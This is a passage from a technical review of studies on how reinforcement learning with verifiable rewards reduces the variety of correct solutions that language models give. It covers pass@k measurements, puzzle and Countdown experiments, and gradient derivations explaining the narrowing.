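where q is again each solution's share of the correct answers. With shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, PCMD is 0.46. Hou and Tang's effective number of solutions equals 1 / (1 − PCMD). Because PCMD ignores wrong answers, it doesn't rise just because a model becomes more accurate.

The team trained Qwen2.5-3B with three RLVR algorithms in each of the five domains, and variety fell in 14 of the 15 comparisons. Before training, the model could solve 73 of 128 Python test problems in more than one way. After training with Dr. GRPO, another GRPO variant, it could do so for as few as 22.

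Much stronger models also show little variety in their solutions. Seven commercial and open models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, correctly answered 99.1% of the problems on the first three difficulty levels. Their average PCMD was 0.232, roughly equivalent to using 1.3 solutions equally often. Among models with under 2 billion parameters, the most varied scored 0.570 but answered only 27.3% of the problems correctly.

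Taking more samples didn't uncover many more solutions. GPT-5.6 Sol found between one and four different solutions to each Python problem in 512 attempts, although most of the problems had hundreds. The researchers couldn't test these models before their reinforcement learning, so the results don't show how much of the narrowness came from RLVR.

A narrow set of answers is harmless if the user needs only one valid colouring, but it matters more if the task changes. The team tested this by taking eight answers from a model and then removing an option from the problem, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained to keep more solutions were more likely to have an answer among the eight that was still valid.

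The team trained those models with a method it calls replay. For each training problem, replay stores one example of every correct solution the model has found, up to 16, and keeps training the model on all of them equally, even those it has found only once. On the easiest level, a 0.5-billion-parameter model trained with Re:Max, the main version of replay, had a pass@8 90% higher than one trained with Dr. GRPO, and 1.9 times the effective number of solutions. Replay adds computation to training, and it can only preserve solutions that the model finds at least once.

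### Fewer routes but better recovery

ModeBench measures finished answers. In *BODHI*, Saha, Sharma and colleagues (2026) used mazes to examine the individual moves that lead to an answer. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 30,000 maze solutions written by a program, then gave it reinforcement learning on 12,000 mazes. Across 1,000 attempts per maze, the model spread its visits less evenly over the maze after reinforcement learning than before.

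On 500 mazes, the distilled model solved 7.6% and the model trained with reinforcement learning solved 13.0%. Saha and colleagues then blocked illegal moves, so that neither model could walk into a wall. The distilled model's success rate rose to 62.6%, while the other model's rose only to 39.2%. Reinforcement learning had apparently taught the model to avoid walls, and the block gave the distilled model the same benefit. When only legal moves were allowed, the distilled model chose better among them. The researchers attribute this to its greater variety, although the success rates alone don't prove it.

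Reinforcement learning narrowed the model's choices but made it more likely to back out of mistakes. Across 2,500 dead ends, the average probability of reversing the last move rose from 0.7% in the distilled model to 15.4% after reinforcement learning. The distilled model probably scored so low because it had imitated finished solutions with few or no dead ends. Even after reinforcement learning, the reversing move had zero probability at 1,824 of the dead ends.

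The mathematics results were similar. The team took 200 partly finished solutions, sampled 128 continuations of each and had another language model group them by meaning. Reinforcement learning reduced the average number of groups by about 2 for Qwen3-8B and 8 for Google's gemma-3-12b. When the team inserted an irrelevant step from a different problem, the Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning was 5.5 points more likely than the distilled one to still reach the right answer.

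### Lucky guesses

One objection to the pass@k comparisons is that base models may reach right answers through bad reasoning. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct. An 8-billion-parameter reasoning model judged each chain several times.

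The base model Qwen2.5-32B caught up with DAPO-Qwen-32B, its RLVR-trained version, when measured by ordinary pass@k. By CoT-Pass@K, the trained model kept a clear lead on AIME 2024 and 2025 at every k up to 1,024. It had little or no lead on MATH-500 and AMC, where the base model could already reason correctly within a few attempts, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

Wen and colleagues also explain how rewarding only the answer can improve reasoning. Suppose 30% of a model's reasoning chains are sound, and that sound chains reach the right answer 90% of the time while flawed ones do so 20% of the time. The average reward is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 0.41. Before scaling, sound chains then have an average advantage of 0.49 and flawed ones −0.21, so training favours sound reasoning even though the reward doesn't check the reasoning directly. The argument works whenever sound chains succeed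 more often than flawed ones. But two sound methods with equal success rates have equal average advantages, so the reward does nothing extra to preserve the rarer one.

Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read chains by hand for grade-school problems that each model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts. The base model had at least one correct chain for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were 5 of 6 and 4 of 6, which is too few problems to confirm or rule out the gap that Wen and colleagues found on that test.

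The automatic judge may also favour the trained model, because the judge had to reject incomplete reasoning as well as wrong reasoning. Wu and colleagues measured an average AIME 2024 response of 1,247 tokens for the base model and 6,908 for the trained model. Some of the base model's rejected chains may therefore have skipped steps without making a mistake.

Lucky guesses probably explain part of the crossover on AIME, but they are a poor explanation for the crossover in code generation, where a program has to pass a set of tests. They can't explain the ModeBench results, because ModeBench measures variety only among correct solutions.

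### When training reaches new problems

Another objection is that most of these experiments trained models for too short a time on too narrow a range of problems. The usual counterexample is ProRL, which used much longer training on more kinds of task. These included puzzles from *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of automatically checked tasks ranging from family relationships to Rubik's cubes. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) cites ProRL's success on some of these puzzles as evidence that reinforcement learning can teach a model to solve problems it couldn't solve before.

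Wu and colleagues found that ProRL gained coverage on a few Reasoning Gym tasks, including a harder version of graph colouring and one-dimensional pattern puzzles, but lost coverage on others, such as family relationships and counting animals' legs. They suggest that the gains came partly from combining skills the model already had and partly from learning to write answers in the required format. Losses outnumbered gains across all their tests, as the table above shows, so ProRL is evidence that longer training can widen coverage on some tasks, but not that it generally does.

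Longer training can also worsen narrowing. When Wu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with DAPO, its pass@256 on OlympiadBench stayed within about 2 points of the initial 88.0% for 120 steps, then fell to 79.7% by step 300. Saha and colleagues cite researchers who attribute such declines to overtraining.

Sun and colleagues' own experiment gives a clearer example of a model learning to solve problems it couldn't solve before. They turned an old puzzle game, *Manufactoria*, into a programming language with its own syntax, and generated problems that no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of problems, the model had to write programs that accept tapes containing a given sequence of colours. Qwen3-4B-Instruct solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts at each. Those 12,800 failures put its average success rate below about 0.02%.

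Ordinary GRPO stalled because every advantage is zero when every rollout fails. The researchers therefore began by giving partial credit for each test a program passed, then switched to rewarding only programs that passed them all. For about 450 steps after the switch, the model passed all the tests less than 1% of the time. Its success rate then rose suddenly, and the model eventually solved every problem in the test set.

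This result shows that RLVR can go beyond what its starting model can practically reach. Such cases may be uncommon, though, because the model needed a reward for incomplete solutions to get started. Tests for code easily provide such a reward, while a check on the final answer to a mathematics problem doesn't.

### What pass@k shows about one long chain

Pass@k measures success across separate chains, so it doesn't measure how much a model searches within each one. Suppose a model learned to make seven independent attempts within a single chain, each with a 10% chance of success, and always recognised a right answer. Its pass@1 would be 52%. Another model that hardly searches could reach the same score by going straight to the right method on 52% of problems.

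Two models sampled the same number of times, k, can also use very different amounts of computation, because their responses differ in length. Across five mathematics tests, Wu and colleagues found that DAPO-Qwen-32B's responses were 3.5 times as long as its base model's, while ProRL's were 38% shorter than its starting model's.

A fall in pass@k at large k is weak evidence that a model settles too early within a chain. In the maze results, the model trained with reinforcement learning took fewer routes across attempts but was more likely to turn back within a single attempt.

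Pass@k is more informative about how much starting again helps. In the two-problem example, going from one attempt to 64 raises the base model's success rate by 90 points and the trained model's by only 5. A user who can check answers and run many attempts may therefore do better with the less reliable model, or with samples from more than one model. D'Aliberti and colleagues found that combining answers from two models covered more solutions than sampling either alone, because different models tended to settle on different solutions.

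## Where the narrowing sits and whether the alternatives survive

When a model keeps giving the same answer to a problem that has several, it may be unable to find the others, or able to find them but unlikely to choose them. Repeated sampling can't separate these cases, because a solution could be missing from 500 samples for either reason. Researchers have to steer the model towards the missing solution and see whether it reaches it.

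### Rare solutions that models can still find

Hou and Tang ran this test on puzzles whose solutions they could list in full. In their main task, the model assigns five entities, E1 to E5, to five values, V1 to V5. Facts such as "E1 is not in V2" rule out pairings until two, four or six complete assignments remain. They also took 48 ZebraLogic puzzles, which are logic grids about who lives in which house, and removed clues until each had two to four solutions. In the prompt, they told the model that any valid solution was acceptable.

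The tests covered four open-weight models, ranging in size from Qwen3-1.7B to gpt-oss-120b. On puzzles with two solutions, the default made up 78 to 88% of valid answers, compared with 57% expected by chance. With six solutions, it made up 58 to 72%, compared with 26%. Any two of the three main models shared a default on 63 to 81% of the symbolic puzzles, compared with about 30% if one of the two picked at random.

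Hou and Tang then added clues that left only one solution. In one of the two-solution puzzles, the clue "E1 is in V3" rules out the solution with E1 in V1, but the model still has to place the other four entities. With these clues, the models gave the target solution 95 to 100% of the time on average. This held even for solutions that made up only 4 to 10% of answers to the original six-solution puzzles. On ZebraLogic, the success rate with clues was lower, at 77 to 100%, but about the same for default and non-default solutions.

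A clue also makes a puzzle easier because it fixes at least one of the five entities. For half of the solutions to the six-solution puzzles, it had to fix two or three. Success therefore shows that a model can produce a solution when a clue singles it out, but the model may not have considered that solution the first time.

Repeating an answer doesn't seem to make the others harder to find. When Hou and Tang left an earlier answer from Olmo-3.1-32B in the conversation, the model became more likely to give that answer again. The increase was 15 points if the model had reached the answer by always taking its most likely next token, and 33 points if the answer was a sampled alternative. The model's success at finding the remaining solutions from clues changed by less than 1 point.

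### Search order and the default

Hou and Tang suggest that models behave as if they search in a fixed order and report the first complete solution they find. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal must each give a talk on a different day from Monday to Wednesday, and Cal can't do Wednesday. Four timetables work. A search in name order first puts Ann on Monday and Ben on Tuesday, but that leaves only Wednesday for Cal, so it moves Ben to Wednesday and gives Cal Tuesday.

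A search that fills the most constrained slot first starts with Cal, who has two possible days while the others have three. It puts Cal on Monday, Ann on Tuesday and Ben on Wednesday. Both searches try the days in the same order and reach valid but different timetables. In one of Hou and Tang's puzzles, both searches fill E1 and E2 first. The name-order search then moves to E3 while the other moves to E4, and they finish with different solutions.

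Programs that solve such puzzles have long filled the most constrained slot first, and the models' answers fit that rule better than name order. Hou and Tang recorded each rule's predictions for 48 new puzzles, each in four versions, before testing any model on them. Where the two predictions differed, 42 to 48% of the three main models' answers matched the most-constrained-first rule and 11 to 16% matched name order. Across all versions, the most-constrained-first rule predicted the model's most common answer 63 to 69% of the time, compared with 21% for a random guess.

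This rule predicts the models' answers, but it may not describe how the models compute them. In these puzzles, the entity with the fewest options is also the one that appears most often in the facts, so a model could be starting with the most frequent name instead.

Changing the order in which the prompt lists the values gives more direct evidence. When Hou and Tang reversed it, the share of answers that gave the newly favoured solution rose by 42 to 49 percentage points. Telling the models which entities and values to try first raised the share that gave the matching solution by 39 to 72 points.

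Random orders therefore produce more varied answers. When each request relabelled the values and shuffled the facts, breadth (the effective number of solutions as a share of all that exist) rose by 28 to 39 points, with almost no change in validity. On the six-solution puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B's answers went from the equivalent of an even spread over 2.5 solutions to an even spread over 4.6. Asking a model to choose a solution at random changed breadth by at most 2 points in either direction. This makes sense if the model reports the first solution it reaches, because the instruction doesn't change the order of the search.

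On ZebraLogic, shuffling raised breadth by a smaller 13 to 26 points, and the defaults persisted more than the search explanation predicted, so something besides prompt order must contribute to them.

### When a chain settles on one solution

These puzzles also show when a model commits to a solution. Several solutions fit all the facts, so correct deduction can't single one out, and the model has to choose at some point. Hou and Tang took valid responses, cut the reasoning at every tenth of its length, and sampled 16 continuations from each cut. They measured how many continuations ended in the same solution as the original response.

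That share typically reached 90% between 40 and 80% of the way through the reasoning, depending on the model and the number of solutions. It also rose sharply around the first trial assignment (a step such as "Suppose E4 = V2"), by 11 points for gpt-oss-20b, 18 for Olmo-3.1-32B and 44 for Qwen3-1.7B. The first trial matched the one the most-constrained-first search would make in 18 of 23 Olmo responses, but only about half the time for the other two models. The samples were small, but the results suggest that commitment builds up over much of the reasoning and that the first trial accounts for a good part of it.

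### A default before reinforcement learning

Hou and Tang also tested Olmo 3 7B Think after each stage of its later training. The default already made up 64.4% of valid answers after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), then 70.2% after preference tuning and 70.1% after RLVR. The success rate with clues stayed above 99% throughout.

RLVR therefore made no measurable difference to the default in this model. The 6-point rise at the preference-tuning stage is hard to interpret because that version also had a different default system prompt. Hou and Tang didn't test the base model, so the default could come from pretraining, SFT or both.

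By contrast, d'Aliberti and colleagues found that variety on ModeBench fell after RLVR. Olmo had already learned to imitate many long reasoning chains before its reinforcement learning began. That imitation may have caused some of the narrowing, so the examples it learned from are worth a closer look.

### Forks in the road

A worked solution shows which path its writer took but often not why. In *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) use "fork in the road" to mean a point where several continuations are viable and the preceding text doesn't give the model enough information to learn which one to choose. They argue that a model trained on many forks learns to rely on irrelevant cues, becomes confident in them, and stops producing the alternatives.

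The test used problems that define letters in terms of one another. A short version might read: a = 3, b = a + 2, c = a + 5, d = b + 1, e = c + 4; what is e? Working forward from a requires a choice between b and c, and only c leads to e. There is no such choice when working backward from e, because e depends only on c, and c only on a. The real problems had two branches of ten steps each.

The team fine-tuned two small models, of 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, on 6,400 forward solutions or on backward solutions to the same task. With backward solutions, the models soon reached nearly perfect pass@k and stayed there. With forward solutions, pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at larger k rose and then fell. By the end of training, the models were highly confident at the fork even when they chose the wrong branch, so further attempts tended to repeat the same mistake.

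Forward and backward solutions differ in more than the fork, so the team also tried adding one sentence to the forward solutions. The sentence listed the letters that the answer depended on, working backward from the answer, and then named the branch to take. This supplied the search that the original forward solutions left out. With the added sentence, pass@32 reached 100% for both models and stayed there.

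Without that sentence, the models seem to have used superficial cues. Shuffling the definitions could change which branch a model chose, even though the problem stayed the same, much as reordering the prompt changed the defaults in Hou and Tang's puzzles.

The same data also affected how much reinforcement learning narrowed the models. Nguyen and colleagues briefly fine-tuned models on forward or backward solutions, then trained them with GRPO. Coverage shrank in the models fine-tuned on forward solutions but held up in those fine-tuned on backward ones. This suggests that reinforcement learning narrows a model most where the model has to make choices it never learned to make.

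In the letter problems, a wrong branch is an error. To study choices between valid methods, the team fine-tuned models on grade-school mathematics problems, with solutions split evenly between ordinary language and Python. In one dataset each problem came with only one kind of solution, and in the other each problem came with both.

With one kind per problem, pass@k at large k rose and then fell sharply, and the models assigned more and more probability to a single kind for each problem. With both kinds per problem, pass@k at large k fell only slightly. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model showed the same pattern. A dataset can therefore look varied overall and still teach a model to use one method on any given problem.

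In models that had already learned to reason, the first word alone could decide the method. The team forced small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 to begin their responses with different words. Starting with "Okay" or "Alright" led to long chains with a lot of checking, which usually helped on mathematics but could hurt on easy questions. When asked for the capital of Greece, a 1.5-billion-parameter model correctly answered Athens if it had to begin with "The", but its reasoning led it to the wrong answer, Thessaloniki, if it had to begin with "Okay".

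### Where the accuracy gain comes from

First words also matter in models trained by reinforcement learning alone. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO, without SFT first. On 120 AIME problems, training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%. The trained model usually opened with "Alright, I have this problem". Sixteen of its responses to the same problem had 3.2 distinct openings on average, compared with 15.6 for the base model.

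To find out where the gain came from, the researchers ran both models on the same partial response. When the models' most likely next tokens differed, the researchers used the trained model's token; otherwise they sampled from the base model. This hybrid took about 4% of its tokens from the trained model but reached a pass@1 of 18.4%, recovering 90.5% of the gain. The method also recovered at least 87% of the gain on MATH-500 for three pairs of models, including a Llama pair.

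The hybrid's responses averaged about 6,200 tokens, so four per cent amounts to roughly 250 borrowed tokens per response. Each borrowed token also affected everything the base model wrote afterwards. The hybrid's responses were nearly twice as long as the base model's own, and almost as long as the trained model's.

The first borrowed token was always "Alright". Forcing the base model to start with that word, with no further help, raised pass@1 to 13.2%, which accounted for 35% of the gain. The later borrowed tokens added another 5.2 points. They appeared throughout the response, and in a sample of successful responses, 26% of them fell in the first fifth of the response. Three-quarters of the later tokens were ordinary changes of wording.

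The gain also depended on which tokens the hybrid borrowed. When the researchers kept the "Alright" opening but used the base model's own top choice wherever the two models disagreed, pass@1 was only 14.7%. Fixed rules for inserting "Wait" made the base model worse, cutting pass@1 to 4.5% in one test, even though the trained model often uses the word. The trained model seems to have learned when "Wait" is useful, which a fixed rule can't reproduce.

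The hybrid also kept more of the base model's variety. Its responses had 9.7 distinct openings out of 16, and its advantage grew with more attempts:

| Method | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |
| Mixture of whole responses | 19.0% | 38.8% | 61.5% |

The mixture in the last row takes each complete response from the trained model with 92% probability and from the base model otherwise. It matches the hybrid on single attempts, so the hybrid's lead at 256 attempts comes from combining the models within a response. The 95% interval for the hybrid's lead over the trained model is 0.8 to 11.0 points. Its lead over the base model is less certain, with an interval of −0.3 to 10.7 points.

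These comparisons use equal numbers of attempts, but the hybrid runs two models at every step, so it isn't a compute-efficient way to solve more problems. The results suggest that most of the accuracy from reinforcement learning doesn't require the full loss of variety that came with it, though they don't show that the base model could have made the same choices alone, since the hybrid had the trained model's help about 250 times per response.

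### Where the variety goes

In *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside*, Zhou and Li (2026) looked for the point in a solution where variety disappears. They used Countdown, a task in which the model combines three or four numbers to reach a target. With the numbers 4, 5, 7 and 9 and a target of 24, both 4 × 7 − 9 + 5 and 4 × 9 − 7 − 5 work. A program listed all valid solutions and grouped them by their first number and operation, so these two are both in the "4 ×" group.

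The probability of solving a problem through a particular opening is then a product:

P(solve through opening b) = P(start with b) × P(finish correctly, given b)

A solution can become rare because the model stops starting that way or because it can no longer finish. Zhou and Li measured both as they trained Qwen2.5-3B with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm than GRPO. Few of the base model's outputs followed the required format, so they compared an early version, at step 50, with the final one at step 275:

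| Measure | Step 50 | Step 275 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems solved per single attempt | 5.1% | 28.5% |
| Problems solved within 256 attempts | 59.6% | 38.5% |
| Valid solutions found within 320 attempts | 33.7% | 11.1% |
| Correct finishes from a supplied opening | 11.3% | 21.2% |

The model's coverage of the valid solutions fell from 56.4% to 28.6% even on the 58 problems that both versions could solve. In a separate series of models trained with GRPO, coverage across all test problems fell from 46.7% to 26.8%.

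Most of the loss occurred before the first arithmetic operation. Zhou and Li took valid solutions written by a program and measured the probability that each version of the model assigned to them. Between steps 25 and 275, the average log-probability fell by 4.50 per token before the first operation and by 0.28 per token after it. The later version gave a typical early token about a ninetieth of its former probability, and a typical later token about three-quarters. Solutions have more tokens after the first operation than before it, but the earlier tokens still accounted for about three-quarters of the total drop.

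Zhou and Li tested whether the model could still finish the solutions it no longer started. They supplied an opening such as "Let me try: 4 *" and let the model continue. At step 275, correct finishes within the chosen group rose from 1.8% without an opening to 21.2% with one. Random arithmetic would complete the sum correctly about 7% of the time.

That twelvefold rise probably overstates the effect. The test prompt seems to have hurt the model when it didn't include an opening, since the model then found any valid solution only 6.0% of the time, compared with its usual 28.5%. The GRPO model didn't have this problem, and its correct finishes within the chosen group rose only from 10.4% to 18.8%. The alternatives were within reach, but the model's chance of finding any valid solution fell from 43.4% to 35.4% when it had to use the supplied opening instead of choosing its own.

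The training that narrowed the model's openings also made it better at finishing from them. Zhou and Li estimate that about two-thirds of the rise in its success came from better execution and one-third from choosing better openings. This fits Qin and colleagues' finding that GRPO mainly reduced elementary errors in carrying out a plan.

It also helps reconcile these results with the token-borrowing experiment, where later choices mattered more than the first word. Zhang and colleagues measured where accuracy comes from, while Zhou and Li measured where variety is lost. A model can lose variety mostly in its opening and still gain much of its accuracy later. Task length also matters, because a Countdown solution has only about 6 to 10 tokens left after its opening, whereas a long mathematics chain has many later points where it can branch or go wrong.

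### From Countdown to mathematics

Ordinary mathematics problems have no complete list of solutions, so Zhou and Li measured how varied the first calculation was. They ran Qwen2.5 models on six mathematics tests before and after reinforcement learning. The entropy of the first calculation fell by 30% at 7 billion parameters and by 41% at 14 billion. Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, hardly changed, so the models could still solve about as many of the test problems despite the loss of variety.

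In one problem, Henry wants to bake twice as many cookies as last year, bakes 15 more than he intended, drops 5 and has 110 left. The base model worked backward from 110 in 10 of its 59 correct responses. The trained model never did so in 64 attempts and nearly always set up an equation instead. Both methods give the right answer, 50 cookies last year, so losing the backward method does no harm on this problem.

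Zhou and Li also supplied the trained 7-billion-parameter model with first calculations that the base model had used but the trained model had never used. It then answered correctly 85% of the time on grade-school problems and 71% on MATH-500. This is weaker evidence than the Countdown result because the model could already solve many of these problems, and a correct final answer doesn't prove that it followed that calculation to the end.

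The Olmo 3 models didn't narrow in the same way. Pass@1 on the six tests rose from 44.7% after SFT to 50.8% after preference tuning and 61.3% after RLVR, while the entropy of the first calculation rose from 1.19 to 1.27 and then fell to 1.14. The final model still solved the cookie problem backward in 6 of 64 attempts. Together with Hou and Tang's puzzle results, this suggests that RLVR narrows models less when they have already imitated long and varied reasoning.

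Imitation can produce more variety on Countdown. Zhou and Li fine-tuned a model on up to eight solutions per problem. Coverage was 47.1% with one solution per problem and 76.6% with eight, compared with 26.8% for the GRPO model. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' finding that variety needs to appear within each problem. But the best imitating model solved only 33.3% of problems on a single attempt, compared with 42.9% for the GRPO model.

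The variety also may not last. When Zhou and Li gave a model trained on four solutions per problem another 500 steps of GRPO, its responses again became highly concentrated. Olmo's broad starting point therefore can't fully explain why it stayed varied. Its reinforcement learning covered many kinds of task instead of a single puzzle, which may have helped, but neither study tested this.

### Lost solutions and unchosen ones

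A solution is unchosen if the model rarely gives it but can produce it with a little help, and lost if that help no longer works. Most of the rare solutions in Hou and Tang's puzzles were clearly unchosen. In Countdown, whether an opening was unchosen or lost depended on how common it had been before.

Zhou and Li found 28 openings that the model had used at least 5% of the time at step 50 and never used in 320 attempts at step 275. When they supplied these openings, the later model finished correctly 52.9% of the time, about as often as the earlier one. On a separate set of problems, they tried 276 openings that the trained model never used, whether or not they had once been common, and it finished only 8.7% of those correctly. The model may never have been able to finish some of these, so the low success rate doesn't prove that training removed an ability.

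Whole problems are harder to classify. The PPO model solved 33 problems at step 50 that it could not solve at step 275, even with 2,048 attempts at each problem. At step 275 it also gave no answer in a readable format on any of them, so the failures could have involved formatting as well as search. When Zhou and Li inserted a workable opening into its failed attempts on these problems, it found a valid solution 22.7% of the time. It succeeded 11.7% of the time when they restarted the attempt without an opening, so a good part of the recovery came from the restart itself.

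A supplied beginning is weaker evidence if researchers cut it from one of the model's successful chains, because it may already contain the plan. In Countdown, such beginnings led to a correct finish 61.7% of the time when cut just before the answer's first operation and 99.9% of the time when cut just after it. Zhou and Li therefore relied on program-written beginnings that reveal only the first number and operation. Even then, the first choice is made for the model, and it may continue differently than it would have after making the same choice itself.

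An unchosen solution is effectively out of reach for someone who only draws more samples. Zhou and Li took 1,024 samples per problem from the trained model and split them in half. Of the 337 openings missing from the first half, 336 were also missing from the second. Asking for a different valid method raised coverage by only 1.4 points.

Supplying the opening worked better, but it required knowing which openings could lead to a solution. In the restarted attempts, the model succeeded 6.9% of the time when given an opening that couldn't lead to one, less often than with no opening. Nobody has the solver's list of workable openings for a new problem, so a search through unfamiliar openings has to use some of its attempts on dead ends.

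## Why rewarding correct answers concentrates probability

A right-or-wrong reward is the same for every correct solution, so it does not favour dropping any of them. If a model answers correctly 90% of the time, its expected reward is 0.9 whether it always uses one method or spreads its correct answers evenly over ten. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) proves that every model that puts all its probability on correct solutions earns the same maximum reward, however it divides that probability among them. The narrowing must therefore have another cause, and researchers have looked for it in the way gradient updates work, in small differences in reward, in the small number of rollouts per problem, and in the effect that training on one problem has on others.

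### How a common solution pulls ahead

Suppose a model chooses among a fixed set of complete solutions to one problem. Each solution i has a score zᵢ, called a logit, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities:

πᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ)

Let rᵢ be 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, so that the success rate J is the sum of πᵢrᵢ. Gradient ascent moves each logit in proportion to its effect on J, which works out as

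dzᵢ/dt = πᵢ(rᵢ − J)

The term in brackets is the solution's advantage. Two correct solutions, a and b, have the same advantage, 1 − J, but the factor πᵢ gives the more common one a larger update. The log of their odds is z_a − z_b, so it grows at the rate

d/dt log(π_a / π_b) = (π_a − π_b)(1 − J)

If a has probability 0.3, b has 0.1 and everything else is wrong, then J is 0.4 and the rate is 0.2 × 0.6, or 0.12. A step of size 1 multiplies the odds by e^0.12, raising them from 3 to about 3.4. The last two columns below show where many small steps lead if all the wrong answers are treated as a single option.

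| | Start | After one step | At 90% success | At 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution a | 30% | 38% | 80% | 95% |
| Solution b | 10% | 11% | 10% | 4% |
| Wrong answers | 60% | 50% | 10% | 1% |
| Odds of a to b | 3 | 3.4 | 8 | 24 |
| Entropy | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.22 |

By the time the success rate *J* reaches 90%, *a* has gained almost all the probability that the wrong answers lost. After that, *b* loses probability too. The drift slows as *J* approaches 1, but it never stops.

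*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) derives a more general rule that also covers unequal rewards. The log odds of method a over method b grow at π_aA_a − π_bA_b, where π is the probability of using a method and A is its advantage, meaning its success rate minus the overall success rate. Under this rule, a common method can pull further ahead of a better but rarer one. Suppose half of a model's attempts use a method that works 60% of the time, 5% use one that works 90% of the time, and the rest use one that works 10% of the time. The overall success rate is 39%, so the common method's update is 0.5 × 0.21, or 0.105, while the best method's is 0.05 × 0.51, or about 0.026. With exact gradients, the best method would eventually catch up, but that could take a very long time.

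Sinha and colleagues divided each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group of rollouts, to cancel the factor πᵢ. On a two-dimensional grid with four equally good regions, ordinary GRPO settled on one region, while the modified version covered all four. This result supports their explanation in this simple setting.

A language model builds its solution one token at a time, and a similar rule applies at each token where the continuations lead to different solutions. Every rollout passes through the first of these tokens, while only some reach any particular later one. This may partly explain why Zhou and Li's Countdown models lost most of their variety before the first arithmetic operation.

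### Why the type of gradient matters

Sinha and colleagues argue that this collapse is inevitable under any optimisation algorithm. But their proof covers only ordinary gradient ascent on the logits, and the natural gradient gives a different result. This method, which Kakade adapted for reinforcement learning in *A Natural Policy Gradient*, measures the size of a step by how much it changes the model's output probabilities rather than how far it moves the parameters. Cen and colleagues derive the update for a softmax model in *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization*. Without an entropy bonus, it multiplies each probability by exp(ηAᵢ), where η is the step size, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1.

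Two correct solutions have the same advantage, so this update multiplies their probabilities by the same factor and leaves the odds between them unchanged. In the example above, a natural-gradient step of size 1 raises a to 48% and b to 16%, so the success rate rises to 64% while the odds stay at exactly 3.

In practice, training estimates the gradient from a few rollouts, which adds noise. If a and b are equally likely and a group contains eight correct rollouts, the chance of an even split is 27%. The rest of the time, one solution gets more reinforcement than the other. Under the natural gradient, this noise moves the odds up or down at random, with no tendency to return to even. Under the ordinary gradient, the drift then amplifies any lead the noise creates.

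Lochab and colleagues observed both effects when they used GRPO to train a small softmax model with three correct outputs. Training concentrated probability on the output that started with the most, or on an arbitrary one if all three started equal. Neither formula describes language-model training exactly, because a language model's outputs all share the same parameters and optimisers such as AdamW rescale the updates.

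### What a KL penalty preserves

Developers can add a penalty for moving away from a reference model, usually the model as it was before reinforcement learning. The penalty is a coefficient β times the KL divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the model that best balances reward against this penalty:

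π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β)

Two solutions with equal rewards keep the odds they had relative to each other in the reference model, because their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor. The natural-gradient update multiplies probabilities in the same way. *Which Features are Best for Successor Features?* (2025) notes that when the penalty is heavy, maximising the penalised reward is equivalent to taking one natural-gradient step from the reference model.

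A small difference in reward can greatly change how often a model produces each correct solution. If one solution earns 0.05 more than another, perhaps as a bonus for brevity, the formula multiplies its odds by exp(0.05/β). With β = 0.01, that is e^5, or about 148, so a model that used to prefer the longer solution by 3 to 1 would end up preferring the shorter one by about 49 to 1. With β = 0.05, the same bonus would multiply the odds by only 2.7. Some developers use no penalty (β = 0), as Lochab and colleagues did in their experiments, and then even with the smallest bonus, the model would maximise its reward by dropping the longer solution completely.

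The formula describes the ideal result, which a real network may not be able to represent. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that in that case a small β can cause collapse even when all correct solutions earn the same reward. The most accurate models that the network can represent tend to concentrate on a few safe outputs. Keeping only one of ten equally likely solutions raises the KL divergence by about 2.3, the natural logarithm of 10. With β = 0.01, this subtracts 0.023 from the reward, so a gain in accuracy of a little over two percentage points is enough to offset it. The paper's prediction is qualitative and depends on a trade-off between accuracy and variety that some networks may not have.

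### What small groups miss

Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of rollouts that all fail or all succeed. Such groups are common because groups are small, often eight rollouts. If a model solves a problem 1% of the time, all eight rollouts fail with probability 0.99^8, or 92.3%, and if it solves the problem 99% of the time, all eight succeed with the same probability. The model therefore learns mostly from problems of intermediate difficulty.

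When a group contains a single success, GRPO weights it heavily. Because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, one correct rollout in a group of eight has an advantage of about 2.65, while if seven of the eight are correct, each has an advantage of only 0.38. A rare success on a hard problem is therefore strongly reinforced, but a rare method that solves an easy problem is reinforced as weakly as any other correct rollout, and only in the few groups where it appears.

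When the rare method doesn't appear in a group, training doesn't directly reinforce it, and it tends to lose probability as other correct solutions gain it. Lochab and colleagues argue that a solution is unlikely to recover once its probability is well below one divided by the group size. Their method counters this by shifting reinforcement towards the rarer correct rollouts.

In large groups, dividing by the standard deviation also multiplies the rate of drift by 1/√(J(1 − J)), where J is the success rate. This factor is about 2 at a success rate of 40% and about 10 at 99%, so GRPO can keep narrowing a model's choice of solutions on problems that it almost always solves.

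### The entropy explanation

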